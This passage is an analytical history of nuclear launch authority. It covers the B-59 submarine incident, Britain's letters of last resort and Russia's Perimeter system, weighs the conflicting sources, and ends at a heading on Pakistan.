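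Nobody in Moscow was sure what had happened, and Khrushchev wrongly thought that Castro had ordered Soviet troops to shoot. In Washington, many of Kennedy's advisers thought the Kremlin had escalated deliberately. Pliyev was ordered not to use the anti-aircraft missiles, and on October 28 Malinovsky told him to keep his fighter aircraft on the ground as well.

The missile that hit the U-2 was conventional, and firing a nuclear weapon would have taken more people and more time. But the deputies had a clear order and a working weapon, and they fired without permission when they could not reach the man who had to give it. The September draft order had covered a similar situation, in which Pliyev could not reach Moscow.

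Malinovsky restricted Pliyev's forces three times in a week, much as the Joint Chiefs restricted their own air-defense forces in Florida. He could do this because his cables reached Pliyev. He seems to have understood how much depended on communications, since on October 23 he had ordered Pliyev to set up a two-way radio connection. Days of American bombing would have put that link at risk just when the temptation to fire would have been greatest.

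### Submarine B-59

On October 1, four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo among its weapons. Captain Valentin Savitsky commanded one of them, B-59. Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard.

American destroyers and aircraft hunted B-59 for days. To make a submarine surface, the Navy dropped practice depth charges about as powerful as hand grenades. It did not know that any of the submarines had a nuclear weapon. The United States had tried to prevent a misunderstanding by sending the signaling procedure to Moscow for the Soviet government, in a telegram listed in the State Department's *October 24, 1962*. But a submerged submarine was almost impossible to contact, and Glaeser thinks it highly unlikely that the procedure ever reached the captains.

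*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) records that the Navy signaled repeatedly on October 27. By then B-59's batteries were nearly empty, and crew members were fainting from the heat. Vadim Orlov, who led the team that intercepted radio signals, wrote that it felt like "sitting in a metal barrel, which somebody is constantly blasting with a sledgehammer", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Near Disaster in ’62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*. The captains had strict orders not to let anyone force them to the surface, but that evening Savitsky had to come up to recharge.

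By Arkhipov's account, the most dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced, although press coverage in 2002 focused on the depth charges. He described the moment at a conference in Moscow in 1997, and the National Security Archive published his talk in English in 2022. When he and Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, American planes passed 20 to 30 meters overhead, shone searchlights at them and fired more than 300 shells. Savitsky was blinded and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that a captain in this position might have dived by instinct, and that nobody would then have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it. He presented this as a hypothetical and did not mention the torpedo or his own role.

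Others said that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo. Orlov's version first appeared in a Russian newspaper in 1995, and the National Security Archive calls his description of the order "controversial". Two other officers on B-59, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, later supported it. The fullest account comes from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. By his account, Savitsky thought war had started, shouted for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the torpedo, but he could not get below because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and not attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, and B-59 signaled to the Americans to stop their provocations.

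| Detail | Evidence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| B-59 had a nuclear torpedo | Soviet planning documents and veterans | Well established |
| The Navy dropped signaling charges and B-59 surfaced | American ships' logs and Soviet veterans | Well established |
| An American plane fired close to the boat | Arkhipov and others aboard | Soviet witnesses only |
| Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo | Orlov, Leonenko, Mikhailov and Ketov | Contested; none of them was on the tower |
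| The blocked stairway delayed him | Ketov | One man, who was on another submarine |

Savitsky had died by the time of the 1997 conference, which left Arkhipov as the only eyewitness to what happened on the tower. He had a motive to play the incident down, since he thought the newspaper story was part of a campaign to defame Soviet officers. The submarine commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention the incident either. The Archive's historians infer that the commanders meant to hide it, though they may have thought it too minor to report. Savitsky probably gave the order, since three men from B-59 said he did, but they may have compared stories over the years. If Ketov was right that the order never reached the torpedo officer, the crew was still several steps from a launch.

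### What permission did Savitsky have?

The orders for the submarines remain secret. A summary from the National Security Archive's 2002 Havana conference, reposted by Daily Kos (2003), described them as allowing the captain to use the torpedo if his boat was "hulled", meaning holed by depth charges or gunfire. If that was the rule, explosions that left the hull intact did not permit him to use it. But a captain who believed that war had begun might not have felt bound by the rule, and nobody in Moscow could have corrected him in time. Moscow had been sent a warning three days earlier that the explosions were only signals, and that warning would have been as useful to the captain as a stricter order.

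Savitsky had been able to fire B-59's nuclear torpedo since he left port. Glaeser considers this ability often unavoidable for forces that may lose contact, but the argument is weaker for B-59 than for a missile submarine. A torpedo meant for nearby ships adds little to a country's ability to retaliate, so a coded lock on it would have done little harm on the "always" side of the dilemma. Without a lock, Savitsky might have fired on the American ships around him. Robert McNamara said thirty years later that the United States would have answered such an attack with nuclear weapons.

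The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, as telling reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Arkhipov is now often mentioned alongside Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed a false missile warning in 1983. If Ketov's account is accurate, Arkhipov deserves much of the credit, but the blocked stairway was also important because it gave him time to see what the Americans were doing. He was also on B-59, rather than one of the other three submarines, by chance.

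### What Soviet leaders concluded

Castro also alarmed Khrushchev by urging him on October 26 to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Kramer notes that Khrushchev had earlier considered putting Castro in command of the Soviet forces on the island, including the Lunas and the Il-28s. Even after the crisis, Soviet leaders planned to leave the tactical weapons in Cuba and eventually hand them over to the Cubans. Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister, changed his mind about this during weeks of talks with Castro. On November 22 he told Castro that an "unpublished law", which he had probably made up, prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. The last warheads left Cuba on December 1.

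Kramer argues that the crisis made Moscow more determined to control its nuclear weapons centrally, through strict procedures and technical devices to prevent unauthorized launches. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union made secret agreements to store warheads in Eastern Europe, but only Soviet troops could enter the bunkers, and its allies had no say in the weapons' use. Kramer thinks that technical devices mattered most for weapons abroad, because an enemy could more easily cut those weapons' links to Moscow. Eisenhower had also worried about broken communications, but he responded by giving commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if communications failed.

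## Britain's letters of last resort

British prime ministers prepare for the possible destruction of their government by handwriting identical letters to the captains of the country's four nuclear missile submarines. A captain may read the orders in these letters of last resort only if a nuclear attack appears to have killed everyone entitled to give him new orders. At least one of the submarines is always on patrol, and since the 1990s they have carried Britain's only nuclear weapons.

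The country's most senior civil servant and most senior military officer first brief a new prime minister on the damage a Trident missile can do. McKeon (2024) writes that the prime minister then receives paper and envelopes and is left alone. Each letter goes into a safe inside another safe aboard a submarine, according to Forces News, and officials destroy it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer in July 2026. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) called writing the letters one of the least known but most important tasks of a new British leader.

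The government has confirmed little beyond the letters' existence. David Cameron told Parliament in 2015 that incoming prime ministers gave submarine commanders written instructions (Parallel Parliament, *Trident Missiles*, 2015).

### The authority of Bomber Command

In the early 1960s Britain's main nuclear force was the Royal Air Force's bombers. Officials expected the prime minister to stay in London during a crisis, consult the American president and then authorize retaliation. In 1961 they began to plan for his absence. They proposed at least two "nuclear deputies", ministers who could decide in his place, and thought one might go to Bomber Command's headquarters at High Wycombe.

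If the prime minister and deputies were all out of reach, the decision fell to the head of Bomber Command. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a blog post based on declassified files, quotes the rule that he could retaliate "under his own responsibility" and with "all means at his disposal" if a nuclear attack hit Britain before anyone had authorized a response. His successors at Strike Command still held a similar authority in the 1980s, but could use it only if nuclear weapons had "actually burst in this country" and they could not get political approval through the established channels.

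This was predelegation, much like Eisenhower's permission to retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. The published British rule was narrower than Eisenhower's full instructions because it did not cover a conventional attack on forces abroad.

The bombers needed such a rule because they had to take off within minutes to escape destruction and could stay in the air only until their fuel ran out. Like American bombers under positive control, they needed a further order to go on to their targets, so someone had to give it while they were still flying. Because a submarine can stay hidden for weeks, officials saw no need to give the fleet commander equivalent authority when Polaris missile submarines took over from the bombers in the late 1960s.

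Instead they planned to use the extra time to find a surviving minister. During a crisis, one nuclear deputy would move to the fleet's headquarters at Northwood, and small groups of ministers and officials could disperse around the country. If London was destroyed, the most senior surviving minister would take control of the submarines. But these plans required some warning, because a surprise attack in peacetime could kill the ministers before they dispersed. Northwood is also close enough to London that it would probably be hit too.

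The letters cover that remaining case. British intelligence considered it unlikely, and Thin Pinstriped Line describes it as practically impossible. But in a June 1983 brief, prepared in case Margaret Thatcher lost the election, officials argued that the deterrent would not be credible in all circumstances if Britain made no provision for this case and the Russians found out.

### What the letters may say

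The options usually listed are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the submarine's commander decide, or to place the submarine under an ally's command. UK Defence Journal traces this list to *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary. The Cabinet Office cooperated with the program, which makes the list somewhat more credible.

An earlier list of the prime minister's options includes no order to hold fire. In Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007), the physicist James Acton quotes what a "veteran nuclear planner" told the historian Peter Hennessy. The prime minister could tell the captain to join the Americans, sail to Australia, "take out Moscow" (or another attacker's capital) or use his own judgment. The evidence for an order to hold fire, the option that matters most to the argument about deterrence, is therefore weaker than its constant repetition suggests.

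It is also unclear whether prime ministers have to choose from a list, since they write the letters by hand and alone. When a journalist asked the Ministry of Defence in July 2026 for any documents on the options, the ministry replied that it had none and that the Cabinet Office administered the letters (Pashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

### How a crew would know

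A missile submarine on patrol receives messages but does not transmit, because transmitting could reveal its position. The captain therefore cannot radio to ask whether the government still exists.

The 1983 brief is the best evidence of how he would find out. It describes the procedure for Polaris submarines:

1. The crew detected signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or heard nothing on any Polaris or other naval broadcast for four hours.
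2. The captain opened an envelope from the commander of the fleet, which set out the circumstances in which he could open another one.
3. If those circumstances applied, he opened the prime minister's letter.

Four hours of silence was therefore enough to open only the first envelope. The circumstances it listed are still secret. Published accounts of today's submarines do not mention a letter from the fleet commander.

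The best source on the current procedure is John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was closely involved in British nuclear command and control from 2008 to 2014. His *United Kingdom* (2019) describes the procedure as complex and exhaustive, with many steps that take "a considerable time". He gives no details because he used only public information, to avoid going to prison. TWZ's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* reports that crews would listen for naval and Ministry of Defence signals and then for BBC Radio 4, but treats the waiting time of a few days as rumor.

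The Radio 4 check is the most famous test, and the claim that it exists seems to rest on Hennessy alone. He wrote that one of the very last tests was to check over several days whether the morning news program *Today* had gone silent. Business Insider and many others repeat this without adding independent evidence. Gower praises Hennessy's book as meticulously researched but does not confirm the test.

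Other versions go further than Hennessy did. Naval Gazing's *Letters of Last Resort* (2026) specifies the station's long-wave signal, and *BBC Long Wave Shutdown*, from the RSGB, a society of radio amateurs, says the signal was used to communicate with the submarines. The BBC switched it off in June 2026, according to RadioToday's *Long wave ends but mast campaign begins* (2026). The BBC had expected the closure since 2022, according to the Irish Times' *BBC shuts down long wave radio service after almost a century* (2026), so the Navy had plenty of time to find a substitute if crews ever relied on the signal.

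A British captain should be able to infer more from radio silence than American officers in the Pacific could around 1960, when their links failed daily. Gower reports that the British system has never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than 50 years, and that at least one route could survive a devastating attack. If he is right, silence on every naval channel would mean that something extraordinary had happened, but the captain could not tell from the silence who had caused it or whether a minister was still alive.

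A civilian broadcast helps mainly with the "never" side of the dilemma, because any sign of normal life gives the captain a reason to leave the letter in the safe. A reader of Naval Gazing pointed out that an attacker could exploit this by broadcasting a fake Radio 4. That would be hard to keep up for days, but nobody authenticates a news program the way officers authenticate a launch order.

### Why the submarines have no coded locks

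British submarines carry no permissive action links. Gower attributes this to the last-resort policy, since a captain could not carry out the instructions in his letter if the code he needed had been destroyed with London.

The Navy also objected to locks on principle. In 1966 the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, urged the defense secretary, Denis Healey, to put British nuclear weapons under "ironclad" control with coded locks. The Navy answered that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might "act in defiance of their clear orders". Neither the Navy nor the Air Force fitted the locks. The BBC found the exchange in the archives in 2007, and HarpGamer's *British nukes were protected by bike locks* preserves its report. The Ministry of Defence defended its safeguards in response, according to Space Daily's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*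 (2007).

Naval Gazing makes a better case against requiring launch codes than the Navy did. An unauthorized launch would require several officers to conspire without anyone noticing, and other crew members would almost certainly interfere. Britain also cannot afford a network as elaborate as the American one for delivering codes after an attack, and it would have less time to send them because it is closer to Russia. Sealing a code in the safe with the letter would not help much, because a captain ready to launch without authority could open the safe as well.

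The main weakness of this case is that it addresses disloyalty and madness but not honest mistakes. Savitsky, on the Soviet submarine B-59, was mistaken rather than disloyal when he reportedly called for his nuclear torpedo. Officers on one submarine also share the same limited information, so agreement among them is a weaker check than it looks. A lock with its code held in London would stop a mistaken crew as reliably as a disloyal one.

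British captains are much less likely to make Savitsky's mistake in a hurry, because in peacetime their missiles are at several days' notice to fire, and an undetected submarine is under no pressure to use them before losing them. But such a mistake would do far more damage, since a submarine could carry up to 40 warheads when Gower wrote. Nobody can recall or redirect a missile after launch, whereas the bombers could turn back.

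Relying on the letter also removes a safeguard. Normally the prime minister authenticates a firing message, and two officers other than the captain check it when it arrives. In the last-resort case there is no message, so the crew must rely on its own conclusion that the government is gone.

### Judging a fact and making the decision

Eisenhower's instructions and the Bomber Command rule allowed a commander to retaliate but did not require it. A letter that says "retaliate" is an order. The prime minister has already decided, and the captain only has to establish whether the condition for retaliating has been met. (The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, a system in which machines checked some conditions of this kind.) If the letter says "use your own judgment", the captain must also decide whether to retaliate.

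| Order in the letter | What the prime minister has decided | What the captain must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | That Britain will strike back | Whether the government is gone and, unless the letter names a target, who attacked |
| Do not retaliate | That Britain will not strike back | Whether the government is gone, and what to do with the submarine |
| Join an ally | That another government will decide | Whether that government survives and who speaks for it |
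| Use your own judgment | Only that the captain may decide | Everything |

Even with a fixed order, a captain may find it difficult to tell whether Britain has been destroyed. A few bombs on London and the main bases might kill everyone with authority over nuclear weapons but leave most of the population alive. When readers of Naval Gazing argued over this case, its author replied that a crew would hear radio traffic and should look for the surviving civil authorities. A captain who wrongly concluded that Britain was gone could bring a second attack on the survivors. Britain stopped targeting its missiles in peacetime in 1994, so his would have no targets set, and he would have to work out who was responsible, perhaps from very little evidence.

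An instruction to "use your own judgment" avoids committing the captain to a response chosen in peacetime, possibly years earlier. Johnson's advisers saw the danger of such a commitment in 1968, when they stopped requiring a full nuclear attack in every case. But the captain would probably know less about the war than any minister would have, and he would have no advisers outside his crew, whereas Bomber Command's chief was a senior officer in a headquarters.

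The "use your own judgment" option is also hard to reconcile with the government's public position. Allison reports in *Only PM controls UK nuclear weapons says minister* that Luke Pollard, a defense minister, has told Parliament that "only the Prime Minister can authorise" the firing of British nuclear weapons. That is true of an order to retaliate, which the prime minister gives in advance, but it is true of "use your own judgment" only in the sense that the prime minister authorizes somebody else to choose.

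In practice, there may be less difference than there seems between a letter ordering retaliation and one forbidding it. Acton heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgment even if ordered to retaliate. A captain could also fire despite an order not to, since he has the means and no government would be left to punish him. Eisenhower had his defense secretary talk to the commanders to make sure they understood his instructions, but a British captain would first read the prime minister's letter when its author was probably dead, and nobody else would have checked it for ambiguity.

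A submarine might also be carrying a former prime minister's letter. Tony Blair was annoyed that a submarine which sailed shortly before he took office in 1997 carried John Major's letter. Liz Truss was in office for only 50 days in 2022, when patrols lasted around 130 days, so perhaps none of her letters went to sea. Under the 1983 brief, Thatcher's instructions lapsed once she was replaced, but her letter would still have been aboard any submarine already on patrol. The Ministry of Defence (2019) refused to disclose how new letters reach a submarine already at sea.

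### Does secrecy preserve deterrence?

Gower argues that the letters deter "whatever the PM has written", because an enemy can never rule out an order to retaliate. This is right about any single letter. An enemy deciding whether to attack cannot read it, so an order to hold fire does not make the attack look safer. By the time a captain opens the letter, deterrence has already failed. A prime minister who thinks killing millions of people in revenge would be pointless can apparently forbid it without weakening deterrence.

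But if prime ministers can secretly choose restraint without weakening deterrence, an enemy should expect some of them to do so. Secrecy hides a prime minister's choice but not the possible reasons for it. The letters therefore leave an enemy unsure whether Britain would retaliate, which falls short of the assured retaliation that Britain's planners wanted.

Doubt about the letter's contents may well be enough to deter an attack. If an enemy thinks that half of all prime ministers would order their captains to hold fire, and that captains obey, it would still face an even chance of losing Moscow or several other cities if it destroyed a country that it could have left alone. The argument fails only if the enemy is confident that a particular prime minister would not retaliate, and sealing the letter does not hide opinions that the prime minister has expressed in public.

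The few known statements about whether to retaliate conflict. James Callaghan, in office from 1976 to 1979, is the only prime minister to have indicated what he would have done. Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* describes him as reluctantly in favor of firing. Healey, who never wrote a letter, reportedly said he would not have retaliated.

Britain formally acknowledged its last-resort arrangements in 2008 and has kept only the contents secret, whereas Eisenhower hid the existence of his instructions. The Ministry of Defence and the Cabinet Office both say they hold no copies of past letters, so nobody will be able to check whether the orders were lawful or clear.

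## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after the leadership's death

Perimeter is a Soviet system, still in service in Russia, for getting a launch order to nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. A small crew in a bunker would send the order, and rockets carrying radio transmitters would broadcast it to the surviving missiles. Perimeter relies on sensors and automatic equipment for much of the work of determining what has happened, which Britain's letters of last resort leave to a submarine's captain. Western writers often call the whole system the Dead Hand, though some people reserve that name for a version with no crew.

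### The fear of losing Moscow

From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union planned to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate with whatever weapons survived. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) cites a Soviet document's assumption that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners could accept such losses as long as someone was alive to give the order and the order reached the launchers.

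Time was short even against missiles fired from the United States. Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been in charge of the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, described the timetable in a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). Satellites would detect a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. That left the leadership a little over ten minutes to decide.

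The Pershing II, a missile that the United States began deploying in West Germany in late 1983, could arrive in about ten minutes or less. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party official who joined the same interview, said its only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow, because it could not reach most Soviet missiles. American officials maintained that it could not reach Moscow either. Kataev's department regarded the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept somebody on duty every night. (A similar worry about short warning led two American analysts to propose an automated system for the United States in 2019.)

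Pershing II cannot have been the original reason for Perimeter, because work on the system began in the 1970s. Leaders might also fail to act while still alive. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) recounts a 1972 exercise in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when he had to push a button and asked his defense minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

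### From the first warning to the launch

In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, has pieced together how they would become able to, largely from a book by Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Some details below come from other accounts.

1. **Warning.** Computers process the signals from satellites and radars, raise an alarm and classify it, for example as "a single target" or "a massive launch". Officers judge whether it is real, though some alarms seem to travel up the chain automatically.
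2. **Activation.** The General Staff's duty officer sets up a conference call, probably with the head of state, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a preliminary command. This is not an order to launch. It allows the communications network to carry such an order, and it gives at least one reserve command post conditional permission to issue one. People make this decision, but they rely on the machines' warning.
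3. **Evidence of an attack.** Sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory by their light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure.
4. **The check for survivors.** Equipment tests whether the bunker still has contact with the leadership and the General Staff. If it does, the leaders decide whether to retaliate, and they may choose not to. In a version that HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a radio hobbyists' wiki, reproduces, the system would shut itself down if contact continued and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack.
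5. **The order.** If there have been explosions and contact is gone, authority passes to the duty crew. By most accounts the crew decides whether to launch.
6. **The broadcast.** Command rockets fly over the country and transmit the launch order.
7. **The launch.** Surviving missiles in silos fire when they receive the signal. Their own crews do nothing and have no say.

American intelligence observed the last two steps on November 13, 1984, when it tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), the General Staff had begun the exercise by sending a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent the launch order to a command rocket at a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a target area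 in Kamchatka. The test showed that the relay worked, but outside observers could not tell whether a person had made a decision at the radio station.

Because of the second step, the crew, unlike Eisenhower's commanders, could not launch on an ordinary day. Blair reports that the activating message contained part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles. Until it arrived, the crew had neither the authority nor the ability to launch. In a 2014 essay, Blair later wrote that the Soviet leadership shunned predelegation because it clashed with a political culture of control from the top. This is true only of standing permission, since a crew that may launch once certain conditions hold has predelegated authority, even if only for the length of a crisis.

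The drawback is that Perimeter might fail to retaliate when it should, which is a failure on the "always" side of the dilemma. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, writes that leaders would normally send the preliminary command only after the warning system had detected an attack. If the first missiles killed them before they had finished their conference call, the crew would never receive its permission. Korobushin, by contrast, said that the system would be switched on during a crisis. This would avoid the problem but leave the system on for days or weeks.

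### How much of it was automatic

Blair's 1993 article gave the public one of its first descriptions of Perimeter. He wrote that a small team had to be present in the bunker "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was totally automated, which would have left the team with no decisions to make.

According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, Yarynich had been Blair's source and later corrected him, making clear that the final decision belonged to the people in the protected command post.

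The journalist David Hoffman, who published the history *The Dead Hand* in 2009, also describes people making the decision. In his account, as Daily Kos (2009) reproduces it, three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. They had a checklist: whether the switch was on, whether all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they were "empowered to launch".

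These accounts agree that a largely automatic process ended with a few people in a bunker, but they differ over whether those people could refuse. Yarynich says they could. Hoffman's word "empowered" suggests the same, but operators can easily come to treat a checklist as an instruction. Podvig considers it unknown how much freedom the operators had. The accounts are not independent, because Hoffman also relied on Yarynich.

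Other former officials contradict one another more sharply. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a version in which sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or could not communicate. His director and the party secretary for military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the automatic trigger "was never realized". Yet Korobushin had told the same interviewer nine months earlier that such a system was in place and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button".

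The man who supposedly blocked the automatic trigger also boasted of it, which is odd. He may have been describing the command rockets and conflated them with the rejected trigger. He may have wanted to impress an American, since he brought up the system to show that American plans to strike Soviet command posts were futile. Or Surikov may have been wrong about what happened to his design after he handed it over. Both records are summaries from notes, so their exact wording is weak evidence. According to Burr and Savranskaya, a third officer, Andrian Danilevich, said that the military had explored automatic systems but "considered them too dangerous and unreliable". They add that several others thought the trigger had been deployed for use only in a crisis.

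The best evidence is a memorandum written at the time by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's defense industry department. He complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. Under this proposal, the leadership would have switched the system to automatic mode when war seemed imminent and told the enemy that it had done so. Belyakov wanted the proposal adopted, so he had no reason to pretend that it had not been. His memorandum is strong evidence that the Soviet Union did not run Perimeter without people at the time. It is weaker evidence against Podvig's view that the equipment had an automatic setting that nobody used.

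The newest claim comes from Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who returned to work on the system in the mid-2000s. He wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia now has the equipment to retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. A person keeps the final decision in the automated mode, while the automatic mode requires no human decision after the leadership has switched it on. Khalin was in a position to know, but he was also praising his own work, and he did not say that anyone had ever used the automatic mode or planned to.

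Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an operator sees a red light and turns a key or the signal goes straight to the circuit, if the aim is to launch when certain conditions hold. He worries more about automation earlier in the chain, when computers assess the warning and leaders decide on the preliminary command.

This argument is persuasive if the operator only watches the light. But one of Podvig's own examples suggests that people can do more. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centers of the missile forces. Only one obeyed, because the others recognized the order as a mistake. A circuit could have done this only if someone had designed it to look for that mistake.

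### Did Perimeter make leaders less hurried?

Yarynich defended Perimeter mainly as a restraint on the Soviet Union's own leaders. In a 2009 *Wired* article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, he and another Russian source, Alexander Zheleznyakov, said the system was meant to stop an overeager leader from launching too soon in a crisis. Zheleznyakov spoke of a need "to cool down all these hotheads".

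Without such a system, a leader who receives an uncertain warning can launch at once and start a nuclear war if the warning is false, or wait and perhaps die before he can respond if it is true. With Perimeter, he can send the preliminary command and wait. The crew can retaliate if warheads land and kill him, but has no grounds to launch if none land.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the warning is real, and an 80 percent chance that a real attack would prevent him from responding. If he launches at once, there is a 90 percent chance that he has attacked a country that had not attacked him. If he waits, there is an 8 percent chance that his country is attacked and never responds. A backup that works nine times out of ten cuts the risk of an unanswered attack to 0.8 percent but doesn't change the risk of a mistaken launch, so waiting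 becomes much easier to accept.

The argument applies only to a leader who fears dying before he can give the order. Perimeter protects the order but not the missiles, so a leader who expected to lose most of his missiles on the ground would still be tempted to fire early. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders felt little of this pressure because they had planned to retaliate with whatever survived an attack. If he is right, they were already fairly free to wait, and Perimeter mattered because it made that plan believable.

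Evidence that Perimeter changed what leaders did is hard to find. The best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, came more than a year before the system entered service in January 1985. In January 1995 Russian radar mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible threat, but no account suggests that anyone sent the preliminary command. Blair maintained that the Soviet Union built its Dead Hand and also adopted launch on warning, meaning a launch before any enemy warhead has exploded. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union preferred to wait for explosions. Russia's published doctrine has mentioned the option of launching on warning since 2020, so Perimeter has not led Moscow to renounce it.

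Perimeter may also have made leaders more willing to take a first step toward a launch. The preliminary command is not a launch order, so, as Podvig notes, the threshold for sending it is not prohibitively high. A leader who would never launch in response to an ambiguous alarm might well activate Perimeter. After that, the remaining safeguards are the sensors, the communications check and the crew.

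When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set the system off, he answered that it was not switched on. That answer covers peacetime, but in a crisis the system would rely on several kinds of sensor to rule out an earthquake, which produces no flash or radiation. An accidental nuclear explosion would be harder to rule out. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile, or even a single explosion, because they would presumably have taken it for an accident, but no published version of the crew's conditions sets a minimum number of explosions.

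The check on communications adds less protection than it seems to, because a single warhead on Moscow would satisfy both tests by producing the flash, the shock and the loss of communications together. The published checklist also has no step for identifying who fired it. President Johnson had stopped requiring an all-out response in 1968, but the command rockets seem to have been built to launch everything that remained. RAND analysts treat a false indication of attack in the Dead Hand system as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war.

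The crew would then be the last chance to stop a mistake, but it would have few reasons to suspect one. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who reported the 1983 alarm as false, had good reasons for doubt: a surprise attack was unlikely, a real one would have involved far more missiles, and the warning system was new and known to be unreliable. In a Perimeter crew's case, the leaders would already have taken the warning seriously enough to send the preliminary command, the instruments would be showing explosions, and nobody would be answering the telephone. Officers who refused to launch would have to believe that all these signs were wrong, or that retaliation was pointless even if they were right, and the army presumably did not choose them for their willingness to believe either.

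Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so, like Eisenhower's instructions, it could do little to deter an attack. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when a journalist described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, in 2009, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". The secrecy does not weaken Yarynich's argument, though, because knowing about Perimeter could calm a Soviet leader even if no American knew about it.

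### What Russia says about the system now

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists but have said little else about it. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that the system was on combat duty. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Vladimir Putin discussed an attack-proof command post and urged officials to keep upgrading the systems that control Russia's nuclear forces, however advanced those systems already were.

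The most famous recent statement about the system was a threat from Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. In July 2025, during a public quarrel with President Trump, he told Trump to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, jokingly describing it as something that does not exist in nature. Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. The exchange provided no information about the system's condition. A year later, the Russian news site ABN24 was still citing it as evidence that the system frightens Americans, relying on an American journalist (Bresler (2026), in *PM*, tells the story).

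Better evidence appeared in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), a joint investigation with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, used Russian procurement records to show that the military had greatly enlarged a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024, the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometers of electric cable.

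The records show a large building project, but they do not support the word "reactivated". Podvig points to a poster published by the Dossier Center that gives a chronology of the unit that runs the bunker. It lists the start of construction in 1982 and no closure since. He adds that the bunker is one of several reserve command posts, and that Perimeter is only one of the systems that could carry an order from it. He thinks the work probably expanded what the bunker can do without changing its purpose.

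Russian state media largely agreed with him that the system had never stopped. *Expert Kazakov* (Belkin, 2026) quotes Alexander Kazakov, a political philosopher, as saying that Perimeter works around the clock all year. Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel, told the same broadcaster that it will set off Russia's nuclear forces if an enemy has struck and contact with the leadership is lost (Tyulyubaeva, 2026). Both men are commentators and do not speak for the government.

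## Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan and North Korea both expect to fight enemies with much stronger conventional forces. Either could lose its weapons, its communications or its leaders in the first days of a war, and neither has anything like the American or Russian command networks. Both seem to keep tight control of their nuclear weapons in peacetime, but it is much less clear how soon they would loosen that control in a crisis.

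### Pakistan's National Command Authority

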